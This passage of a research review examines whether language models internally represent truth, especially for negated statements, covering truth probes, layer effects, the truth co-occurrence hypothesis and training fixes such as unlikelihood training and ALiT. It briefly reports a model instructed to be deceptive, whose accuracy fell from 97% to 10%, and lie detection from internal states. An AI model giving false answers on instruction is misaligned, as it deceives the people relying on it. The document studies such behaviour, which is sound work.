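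They also measured the correlation between the truth of the statements and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave them. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls perfectly as the other rises.

| Statement | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| "The city of … is not in …" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
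| "The Spanish word … does not mean …" | −0.89 |

In a model about 200 times the size of BERT-large, the false negated statements still tended to be more probable than the true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country was France. Sentences about Paris, Texas, might explain that one result, but the correlation holds across the whole set of statements. As with the robin sentences, though, hardly anyone would write some of the true statements, such as that a Spanish word for "nose" does not mean "giraffe".

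True negated statements tend to be less likely than false ones here, so they can show whether a probe has found truth or likelihood. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on text that was neither true nor false, where the last token was either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where true statements were less likely. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better in the two larger models. The internal states of these larger models therefore contain information about truth that likelihood doesn't account for.

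Probes trained on statements about cities together with their negations also did better on other subjects, mainly because they improved on the negated Spanish statements. In a balanced set like this, closely associated words appear in the true statements in one half and the false statements in the other, so the probe can't use association to tell true from false and has to rely on something else. Levinstein and Herrmann had less success with a similar remedy, but they used a different model and more varied statements.

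### A general direction and one that flips

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures by separating two directions. Along the general direction, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction also separates true statements from false ones, but the sides are swapped for negated statements.

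Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write this as a formula. In slightly different notation, the state for a statement is roughly

h ≈ m + y × G + y × p × P

where m is the average state for statements of that kind, G is the general direction and P is the polarity-dependent one. The label y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The product y × p is 1 for "Germany is a member of NATO" and also for "Germany is not a member of NATO". In simple statements like these, then, the polarity-dependent direction records whether the two names belong together.

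*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how to calculate the general direction, G, and the polarity-dependent direction, P, from the four kinds of statement. Let A be the average state for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let N be the same difference for negated statements. In the formula, A is proportional to G + P and N to G − P. Adding A and N therefore leaves only G, and subtracting N from A leaves only P.

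The formula also predicts how an affirmative-trained probe will do on negated statements. Suppose that its weights point along G + P. The average gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is then

2 × (G + P) · (G − P) = 2 × (|G|² − |P|²)

where |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two directions. If the general direction is longer, the gap is positive and the probe transfers to negated statements. If the two are equally long, the probe can't tell true from false negated statements on average. If the polarity-dependent direction is longer, the gap is negative and the probe tends to get them backwards. With invented lengths of 1 for G and 2 for P, the gap would be 2 × (1 − 4) = −6.

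RoBERTa's results look like the last of these cases. A long P would explain the 26% accuracy on negated statements, and a short G would explain why a linear probe trained on both kinds of statement still reached 64% on each.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 8B. They found them in the base version of LLaMA 3 8B too, so a general direction can appear without post-training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way prediction alone could produce it. According to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on the general direction sorted simple statements with 94% accuracy. It also detected 95% of the lies in scenarios where the model itself produced them, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

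In the discussion below that summary, a reader asked whether the general direction might be several narrower features that might not occur together in new kinds of text. According to the reply, the experiments could not rule this out, but the direction had worked on topics and types of sentence that were not in its training set.

### Layers and model size

Whether a probe transfers to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

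Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures reported by Levinstein and Herrmann come from the models rather than the probes, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could succeed on a topic while doing only slightly better than guessing. They also tested each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

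That choice matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test at every layer. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and they took their statements about cities from Marks and Tegmark. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on other affirmative statements. In layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the probe worked well on both kinds of statement.

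They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of the two directions.

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | Larger | Smaller |

As the formula predicts, the probe gets negated statements backwards when the polarity-dependent direction is stronger than the general one, and it transfers to them when the general one is stronger. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in its early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers.

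The simplest interpretation is that the model first computes whether a city and a country belong together and only later combines the result with "not". Poulis and colleagues argue that Bürger and colleagues mistook a temporary stage for a general property of truth directions because they happened to look at layer 12, in the middle of the transition. The same objection partly applies to Bao and colleagues, who also tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. A few layers later, probes in that model might have transferred to more than four topics, which would narrow the gap between it and the larger models.

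*Social Priors* (2026) calculated the general direction in a larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, and found a cleaner result. The direction separated true from false statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and again among negated ones. On 200 other statements, the same direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in the 15 models the study compared. But with a strict threshold that let only 1% of false statements pass as true, it typically recognized only half of the true ones.

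Even in the later layers, truth directions can change with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts were almost unrelated to those they had found without it. Probes also did poorly on statements that required counting, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on statements of that kind reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on an easier version with two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements.

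### From internal states to answers

None of these tests can separate truth from what is commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that nobody disputes, so a probe for "commonly believed" would score as well as a probe for truth. Negation doesn't help, because "Paris is not in Australia" is both true and commonly believed. To separate the two, researchers would need statements that many people get wrong, such as the superstition about broken mirrors.

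The timing of the measurement also limits what a probe can show about prediction. Most truth probes read the model's state after it has processed the whole statement. But to avoid writing "The city of Paris is not in France", a model has to use its information about Paris before "France" appears. A model could therefore have states that clearly mark the finished sentence as false and still give "France" the highest probability one word earlier. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the internal states clearly separated true statements from false ones, including negated statements.

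To find out whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers have to change its states and see what happens to its answers. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two Spanish translations labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to label. They then shifted the states at the end of the third statement along a probe's direction. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of the shift was

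effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. For true statements, an effect of 1 means that the model labeled them "FALSE" as confidently as it did false ones. The directions in the table run from the average false statement to the average true one, except for the text that was neither true nor false, where the direction runs from unlikely to likely endings.

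| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The effects are large, and including negated statements in the probes' training data made them larger. The models evidently use something along these directions when they label a statement, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much they use its direction. Logistic regression, a standard way of training linear probes, was about as accurate on the Spanish statements, yet its direction for cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The direction for likely text was surprisingly effective, despite being a poor guide to truth. One reason may be that this experiment tested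 only affirmative statements, for which truth and likelihood almost coincide. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models use a truth direction to judge negated statements.

Models' answers to direct questions give some evidence that they represent truth, at least after post-training. Long and colleagues asked seven open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters to label statements on Bao and colleagues' six topics "True" or "False". The models correctly labeled 94% to 98% of the affirmative statements and 90% to 98% of the negated ones. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower on negated statements for Gemma 2 2B and less than one point lower for Llama 3.1 70B. But the answers also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to be deceptive, its accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%.

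In some base models, whether a statement is true can easily be read from the model's internal states but hardly affects its answers. Laubrock found two such models. In both, a probe identified every true negated statement, but one model's answers were only weakly related to the truth and the other's tended to be the reverse of it.

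## Can predicting text be enough to learn what is true?

Base models are trained only to predict text, with no term for truth in the training loss, yet probes can classify simple statements as true or false from these models' internal states. The strongest reply to the claim starts from this result. A model can learn what is true without any direct reward for truth if knowing it makes text easier to predict.

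### Reliable and unreliable writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest one way a model could learn what is true by predicting text. Some internet sources are more reliable than others, and the reliable ones may share other features, such as a formal style. A model can then infer from the start of a text what kind of source produced it and predict the rest accordingly. Joshi and colleagues call the shared character of such a group of sources a persona.

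One experiment tested the idea with made-up arithmetic. Each operator had a "true" meaning and a "false" one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, for example, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would truly give 5 and falsely give 1. Four imaginary writers produced the equations, and each equation was labeled with its writer's name. In one corpus, two writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In another corpus, each writer was reliable about different operators.

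Joshi and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict the equations. They then trained probes to predict, just before a model answered, whether its answer would be true. When some writers were reliable about everything, the probes did better, even on operators left out of their training. But the researchers had chosen at random which meaning of each operator counted as true. The model could learn only that certain writers agreed with one another, and the unreliable writers did so just as much.

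### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues propose a simpler version that needs no names or differences in style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that classifies this claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability after "and that the Earth is".

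They tested the hypothesis in a toy world where every text has four parts, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". The texts follow three rules:

1. Every subject has one correct attribute, as "Paris" is for "the capital of France".
2. With probability ρ, the text is true, and both attributes are correct.
3. Otherwise the text is false, and both attributes are random draws from a list of N.

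The first attribute shows which kind of text this is, and that helps with predicting the second. Suppose that a model has memorized all the correct attributes but ignores this clue. If N is large, its best option is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and to spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. Its average loss on the second attribute is then

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log N

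A model that uses the clue has no loss on true texts, because it knows the answer, and a loss of log N on false ones, where it has to guess. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log N. The difference between the two is

gain = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain it is whether a text is true. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The gain is largest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. When 99% are true, it is about 0.08 bits, because a model that assumed every text was true would rarely be wrong.

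### Memorizing first, checking later

Even that small gain was enough for a model to learn to tell true texts from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the texts true. Within 1,000 batches of 128 texts each, it had memorized the correct attributes, but it also predicted the correct second attribute in false texts, where that prediction was usually wrong. A linear probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. Around then, the model also began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts.

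The network separates true statements from false ones by comparing the attribute it has memorized with the one in the text. In a simplified version of the network, the subject "the capital of France" adds "Paris" to the internal state, and the word "Paris" in the text subtracts it again. If the text has "Rome" instead, the two don't cancel, and a remainder stays in the state. The network then rescales all states to the same length. After a true statement, the state contains little besides the prediction of the second attribute, so rescaling strengthens that prediction. After a false one, the remainder takes up part of the length, so the prediction is weaker.

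The model therefore uses its truth signal to imitate both true and false text. When Ravfogel and colleagues made every text true, the signal appeared in the simplified model but not in the fully trained one. If every text is true, checking for false ones does not improve the model's predictions. Training only on true statements could remove imitative falsehoods, but it might also make the model less likely to learn to tell true statements from false ones.

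### Does real text reward tracking truth?

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis on real text using 2,913 articles from MAVEN-FACT, a collection with labels for the events each article mentions. Among the events whose status was certain, 2.09% had the label "false". If false events were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

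The effect is real but weak. If one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%. At these rates, knowing whether one event is true would improve a model's prediction of whether another is true by only about 0.0003 bits, compared with about 0.15 bits if the two always matched. A model can combine evidence from many events, so the total gain could be larger.

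The labels are a bigger problem. They follow a scheme called FactBank, which records whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is right. An article that correctly reports that a storm did not kill anyone contains a "false" event, the killing. The figures therefore show that events labeled as not having happened cluster in the same articles, which is not direct evidence that false statements do.

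Experiments with trained models give some support to this hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak. The correct completion of the next sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the model's internal states from the average for false sentences toward the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more likely. However, the model could also have picked up the pattern from the prompt, as the Qwen3 models did when their examples set a misleading rule.

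Pythia-6.9B learned in a similar order to the toy model, but more gradually. In the table, the uncertainty gap is how much less certain the model was about its next word after false statements than after true ones, and the last column is the AUROC of a probe that predicts whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Uncertainty gap | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
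| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Here the truth signal grew while the model was still learning facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling produced it. They present their mechanism as one of several possible ways such a signal could arise.

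### "True" means frequent, and nothing says "not"

In the toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. If most texts said that a broken mirror brings bad luck, the model would treat that claim as true and the correct one as false. The hypothesis can therefore explain how a model learns to recognize claims that contradict most of its training text, but this helps the model tell true claims from false ones only where most of the text is right.

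The toy world also contains no negation, and its mechanism would get negated statements backwards. In "Havana is not the capital of Cuba", the word "Cuba" matches what the model has memorized about Havana, so the comparison would mark the sentence as true. The model would need another step to reverse the result after "not". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* notes that probes trained on affirmative statements can also fail on negated ones.

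Under the hypothesis, a model could still learn that step from predicting text. Someone who writes that Havana is not the capital of Cuba is probably wrong about other things, so recognizing that the sentence is false would help the model predict the rest of the text. But people rarely write such sentences, and nobody has reported a version of the experiment that includes "not".

### When the corpus contradicts itself

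The toy model can tell from the first attribute whether to expect a true or a false one next. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed such clues. Each of 5,000 math problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions]

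The total includes every wrong solution that the program generating the problems could have produced. A model that only matches the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution exactly 50% of this total. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading, because a model that cannot predict which error will appear divides its probability among many. The correct solution can then be more probable than each wrong one without getting more than half the total.

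A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0% when the errors were random. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was 48.8%. It was below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast on new problems, with shares of 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against errors that followed a consistent rule.

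The 59% departs from the training frequencies in a direction that happens to favor the truth, so errors of generalization don't always favor falsehood. One possible explanation is that a single rule covers all the correct solutions, while a model has to memorize random errors one by one. But two experiments Krestnikov designed to test this explanation did not confirm it, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus.

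Frequency mattered more when the false rule was consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. Krestnikov concludes that the training objective contains no inherent "truth compass" in these settings. Consistency alone does not decide the outcome, though, because the correct solutions had a share of 55.6% against a different false rule, the one exception.

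### Learning what follows from what

Another argument is about what sentences mean, including negated ones, rather than which facts are true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a perfect model of text contains information about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

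Their simplest proof assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. In an invented example, John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability. A speaker who knows how many he has writes two sentences in a row, choosing each at random from the true ones among "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". The last two sentences are both true if he has two cats, so the probability that he has two cats and the speaker writes a particular pair of them is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12.

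| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/12 |
| John has two cats | John has two cats | 1/12 |
| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/12 |
| John has a cat | John has a cat | 5/12 |
| John has no cats | John has a cat | 0 |

After "John has two cats", the speaker is as likely to write "John has a cat" as to repeat the first sentence. These probabilities are equal only when the first sentence entails the second. Any situation where the first was true and the second false would add to the probability of repeating the first sentence but not to the probability of the pair. "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats", because the probability of writing the first and then the second is 1/12, less than the 5/12 probability of writing the first twice. The zero in the last row shows a contradiction, so the frequencies also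 contain information about the word "no".

Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. The main proof therefore assumes that speakers want to be informative and brief, and that their listeners take in everything the first time, so repeating something adds no information. For two sentences x and y, x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

In other words, adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on this kind of speaker. If differences in meaning always change the probability of some text, a perfect model contains enough information to recover the meaning, although the proof doesn't show how.

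This is a good answer to the claim that text contains no information about what "not" means. It is a weaker answer to the argument from resemblance, which concerns imperfect models in rare contexts, because a perfect model would not make the error about "Birds cannot fly". Counting sentences instead of using a perfect model would take too much text for all but very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test to four-word sentences would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many.

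The test also depends on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, which people rarely do. A model can estimate that probability badly and barely raise its average loss, just as it can with "Birds cannot". For this reason, Merrill and colleagues doubted that the test would work on the models of the time. They tried it only on an artificial language with seven sentences, where even a simple model that predicted each word from the previous two separated entailed pairs from others better than chance.

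Recovering entailment would not be enough to determine which sentences are true. The proof assumes that speakers say what they believe, and their beliefs can be wrong. A model could learn that "Birds cannot fly" contradicts "Birds can fly" without learning which is true.

### The test on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs with human labels. The test detected entailment better than chance, but with its direction reversed. The theory predicts that speakers avoid sentences that already follow from what they have said, but the models gave such sentences a higher probability than the theory allows. The reversed test worked better in models that predicted text better, and it improved as Pythia-12B was trained.

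A likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In six kinds of text, from books to restaurant reviews, Merrill, Wu and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Under the theory, the rate should have been below 0.01%. Many of these sentences repeated an earlier point, as when a reviewer who had complained about a lemon in a beer added that it was not an orange but a lemon. Others summed up or drew a conclusion.

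Resemblance could also explain the reversal. An entailed sentence usually shares a topic, and often words, with the sentence before it, and both raise the probability a model gives it. The reversed test did better than a comparison based on sentence length, but that comparison does not control for shared words and topics. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the models have learned entailment from prediction.

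Simple inferences with "and" and "or" mostly followed the original theory, so logical words may behave differently from other words. But in a correction to the 2022 proof, the researchers noted that the test can mistake some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other for entailment. This is a problem for negation in particular, because testing whether a model understands "not" requires telling these two cases apart.

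### An attempted proof that "not" must cause errors

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue for the opposite conclusion, that logical errors are unavoidable for models of this kind. They start from two premises:

- **"Not" is one more word.** Attention combines information from all words through the same kind of weighted sum. Logicians, by contrast, treat "not" as an operation on the whole statement that it negates.
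- **Likely text is what the model affirms.** A model affirms whichever continuation the software selects using the probabilities of strings of words.

They define a strong hallucination as a case where the model's probability for a claim is far from any probability that would be reasonable, whatever the facts. A claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. But a language model divides its probability among all possible strings, so if any other string has a probability above zero,

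P("Birds can fly") + P("Birds cannot fly") < 1

No reasonable set of beliefs has this property, so Asher and Bhar conclude that the model must strongly hallucinate. Logical truths cause a similar problem, because every sentence of the form "It is not the case that Q and not Q" should have a probability of 1, but a model can't give that probability to several strings at once.

The arithmetic is correct, but the proof treats the likelihood of a sentence as the probability that it is true. A model that completes "Birds" with "can fly" 60% of the time and "lay eggs" 40% of the time never writes "Birds cannot fly" or any other falsehood about birds in general. Yet its probabilities for "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly" add up to only 0.6, so it meets the condition for a strong hallucination. The proof shows that string probabilities are not degrees of belief, but it doesn't show whether a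 model will write something false.

Asher and Bhar also argue that a model must eventually make a mistake in a long enough chain of reasoning, because each step lowers the probability of the whole chain. If every correct step has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities would probably leave this chain, though it might leave it for another valid one. But a model that always takes the most probable step would complete the chain without error, because each correct step remains more likely than any wrong one, however improbable the whole chain becomes.

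Evidence about how models work internally weakens the premise that they treat "not" like any other word. The formula for attention is the same for every word, but its weights depend on the words, and other calculations follow it. Zhou and colleagues found that models combine "not" with the phrase it negates and build a representation of the result. This doesn't refute the proof, which never uses that premise. The proof would apply equally to a model that processed "not" perfectly, as long as the model assigned probabilities to strings.

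Asher and Bhar accept that models may have some grasp of negation in simple contexts, as one of their own experiments illustrates. They gave BERT short statements, for example that there was or was not a car of a certain color, and compared the internal states that summarize each text. The states for affirmative and negated versions were almost identical, with similarities between 0.986 and 1. After further training on question answering, the large models answered every yes-or-no question about such statements correctly. They explain that the task allowed only two answers, one of which had to be right. In that setting the probabilities of the two answers can add up to 1, so the objection no longer applies.

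### Never the target, but possible to learn

The claim that prediction never aims at truth still holds. Even in the toy world built to make truth useful, the model learned to predict falsehoods after falsehoods, and Krestnikov's models followed a consistent false rule when it was more common than the correct one. A model trained to predict text learns about truth to the extent that truth helps it predict, which depends on the text.

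A model can learn what is true from prediction, even for negated statements. Kassner and colleagues trained a BERT model only on prediction, and it learned to complete most unseen negated facts once each pair of opposites appeared often enough. The largest version of PaLM, a base model, answered most negated questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning.

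## What changes when models are trained on more than prediction?

Ordinary text shows a model which word a writer chose, but not which other words would have been false. Several training methods add this information. BERT's success with true-or-false labels on Kassner and Schütze's artificial corpus was an early sign that this could work. Such training might change a model's internal representations, how it uses them to answer, or both.

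### Penalizing the wrong word

The most direct remedy is to lower the probability of the word that "not" makes false. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, did this with BERT-base. They wrote a program that negated Wikipedia sentences using grammatical rules, and a native English speaker judged 94 of 100 sample negations to be correct. Each training example put a sentence before its own negation, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". The training program then added a penalty for the word "soul":

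penalty = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that BERT gives to "soul" in the gap. The penalty is 0.01 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. This loss penalizes a high probability for a wrong word, whereas the usual loss penalizes a low probability for the right word. Sean Welleck and colleagues had introduced this method, called unlikelihood training, to stop models from repeating themselves.

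Each pair needs its first sentence because most negated sentences are not false on their own. "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" is true of nearly everyone. It becomes a contradiction only after a sentence saying that he did advocate them. To preserve what BERT had already learned, Hosseini and colleagues also trained it on pairs that repeated the same sentence and on ordinary Wikipedia text, and added a penalty for departing from its original predictions.

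The trained model was tested on Kassner and Schütze's negated facts, and the table shows the percentage of errors. BERT made an error when its top answer was the word that belongs in the affirmative sentence. The control model received only the training that preserves the original predictions.

| Source of the facts | Original BERT-base | Control | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
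| ConceptNet | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Wikidata | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Births and deaths | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.9 |

The original error rate is low mainly because BERT completed only about 17% of the affirmative prompts correctly on average, so it usually had no correct answer to repeat after "not". Before the training, it gave the forbidden word in negated prompts about half as often as it gave the correct word in affirmative ones. Afterwards, it did so less than a quarter as often, while its score on affirmative prompts stayed the same. For example, "Apple" was originally the top answer to both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by", with a probability of about 0.17 each time. After the training, it fell to third place in the negated sentence, behind "Microsoft" and "Google", with a probability of about 0.05.

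The method was fragile, however. Without the first sentence in each pair, the average error was 8.1%, no better than the control. The same settings did not improve BERT-large's results. A learning rate ten times as high reduced the average error from 9.2% to 7.7%, but the score on affirmative prompts fell from 19.4% to 15.7%, so some of the improvement may have come from forgetting facts.

In *NLMs*, Singh, Kumar and Sridhar (2023) later reported error rates of 1.1% for BERT-base and 0.78% for BERT-large. They trained the models on 25,000 pairs of opening sentences from Wikipedia pages, with the second sentence either left as written or negated. The models had to fill gaps in the second sentence and distinguish the negated pairs from the unchanged ones. To limit forgetting, the researchers penalized changes to the parameters that mattered most for what the models had already learned.

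### Does avoiding a word mean recognizing a falsehood?

A model can learn to avoid a word after "not" without learning that the sentence would be false. In Hosseini and colleagues' training pairs, the penalized word always appeared in the preceding sentence. BERT could therefore reduce the penalty by learning a crude rule, such as never completing a negated sentence with the word it would otherwise rank highest. This rule would work well on the negated facts, where only one word counts as an error. But if "fish" were the highest-ranked word for "A whale is not a ___", the rule would discourage a true answer.

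Singh, Goel and colleagues trained probes to detect truth from this model's internal states, and the probes did no better than they did on models without the extra training. This result supports the objection. So far, the evidence indicates that unlikelihood training changed BERT's answers without changing how it represented truth.

One result suggests that unlikelihood training taught BERT something more useful than avoiding a word. Hosseini and colleagues trained both versions of BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a small collection of these problems, the version with unlikelihood training judged 74.5% of the pairs containing negations correctly, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary version. On two much larger collections, its advantage was less than two percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer training on those collections made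 the model forget what it had learned about negation.

### Demanding more when the model is confident

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* attributes repeated answers to a response to "not" that is too weak. Its remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), strengthens that response, and does so more when the model is more confident in its original answer. (Logits are a model's word scores.) The method has four steps:

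1. Run the unmodified model on an ordinary question and its negated version, and record the scores for the first token of the answer.
2. Find m, the lead of the top answer over the runner-up on the ordinary question. A larger lead means a more confident model.
3. Extend the change that "not" caused until some other word leads the original answer by at least m.
4. Train the model to match the probabilities that result from these extended scores.

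The formula for the extended scores is

target score = ordinary score + β × (negated score − ordinary score)

When β = 1, the target is the model's own response to the negated question. The method uses the smallest β of at least 1 that gives the required lead, up to a limit of 20.

In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the ordinary question, so m is 4. On the negated question, "Madrid" falls to 8 and "Paris" rises to 7, so "Madrid" is still ahead. Each unit of β moves the gap 3 points in favor of "Paris". The score of "Paris" minus that of "Madrid" has to go from −4 to 4, so β must be 8/3 (about 2.7). The target scores are then about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started with a lead of only 1, the same score changes would already have put "Paris" ahead by 2, and β would have stayed at 1.

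The full training loss is

loss = D(model, target) + 4 × (change in ordinary predictions)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities on the negated question. The second term penalizes the model for changing its predictions on questions without a negation.

### Comparing four kinds of training

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, which had already been through post-training, on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA. They compared ALiT with three other methods:

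- **Unlikelihood training** penalized the original answer to the negated question.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type, such as another country's capital.
- **Direct preference optimization** trained the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one.

All three included the same penalty for changing ordinary predictions. The table covers questions whose ordinary version the model answered correctly. An answer of the right kind to the question about Spain would be another city. Each figure in the two columns for answers of the right kind is the published rate of changed answers multiplied by the share of changed answers that were of the right kind. The last column is the average score on four standard tests of general ability.

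| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Changed to the right kind, PopQA | Changed to the right kind, five other sources | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 58.0% | 45.4% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 96.4% | 82.9% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 53.9% | 51.6% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 96.8% | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 100% | 42.8% | 52.2% | 77.4% |

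Unlikelihood training almost eliminated repeated answers, but nearly half of the new answers on PopQA were of the wrong kind. By the stricter measure, the model did slightly worse than with no extra training. This is the best evidence for the objection that penalizing a word teaches a model to avoid it without teaching it what to say instead. The comparison with BERT is approximate, because this version used a much larger model and did not put the affirmative sentence before the negated one. An answer of the wrong kind can also be literally true, as in "The capital of Spain is not a banana."

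Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few answers, although its results in the table look as good as ALiT's. On average, one answer made up about 92% of the model's replies to negated PopQA questions of the same type, compared with about 13% for ALiT and 9% for the untrained model. Repeating that answer is wrong when it is the one the question says to avoid, and in those cases supervised fine-tuning reduced the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%.

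ALiT had little effect on the model's other abilities. The model's score fell from 58.3% to 57.7% on MMLU-Pro exam questions, from 83.8% to 83.4% on choosing natural endings for short texts, and from 89.9% to 89.2% on school mathematics, while its score on following instructions rose slightly. The method also worked on invented families and on images, although the training included only general facts, so the model probably learned more than a list of answers to avoid.

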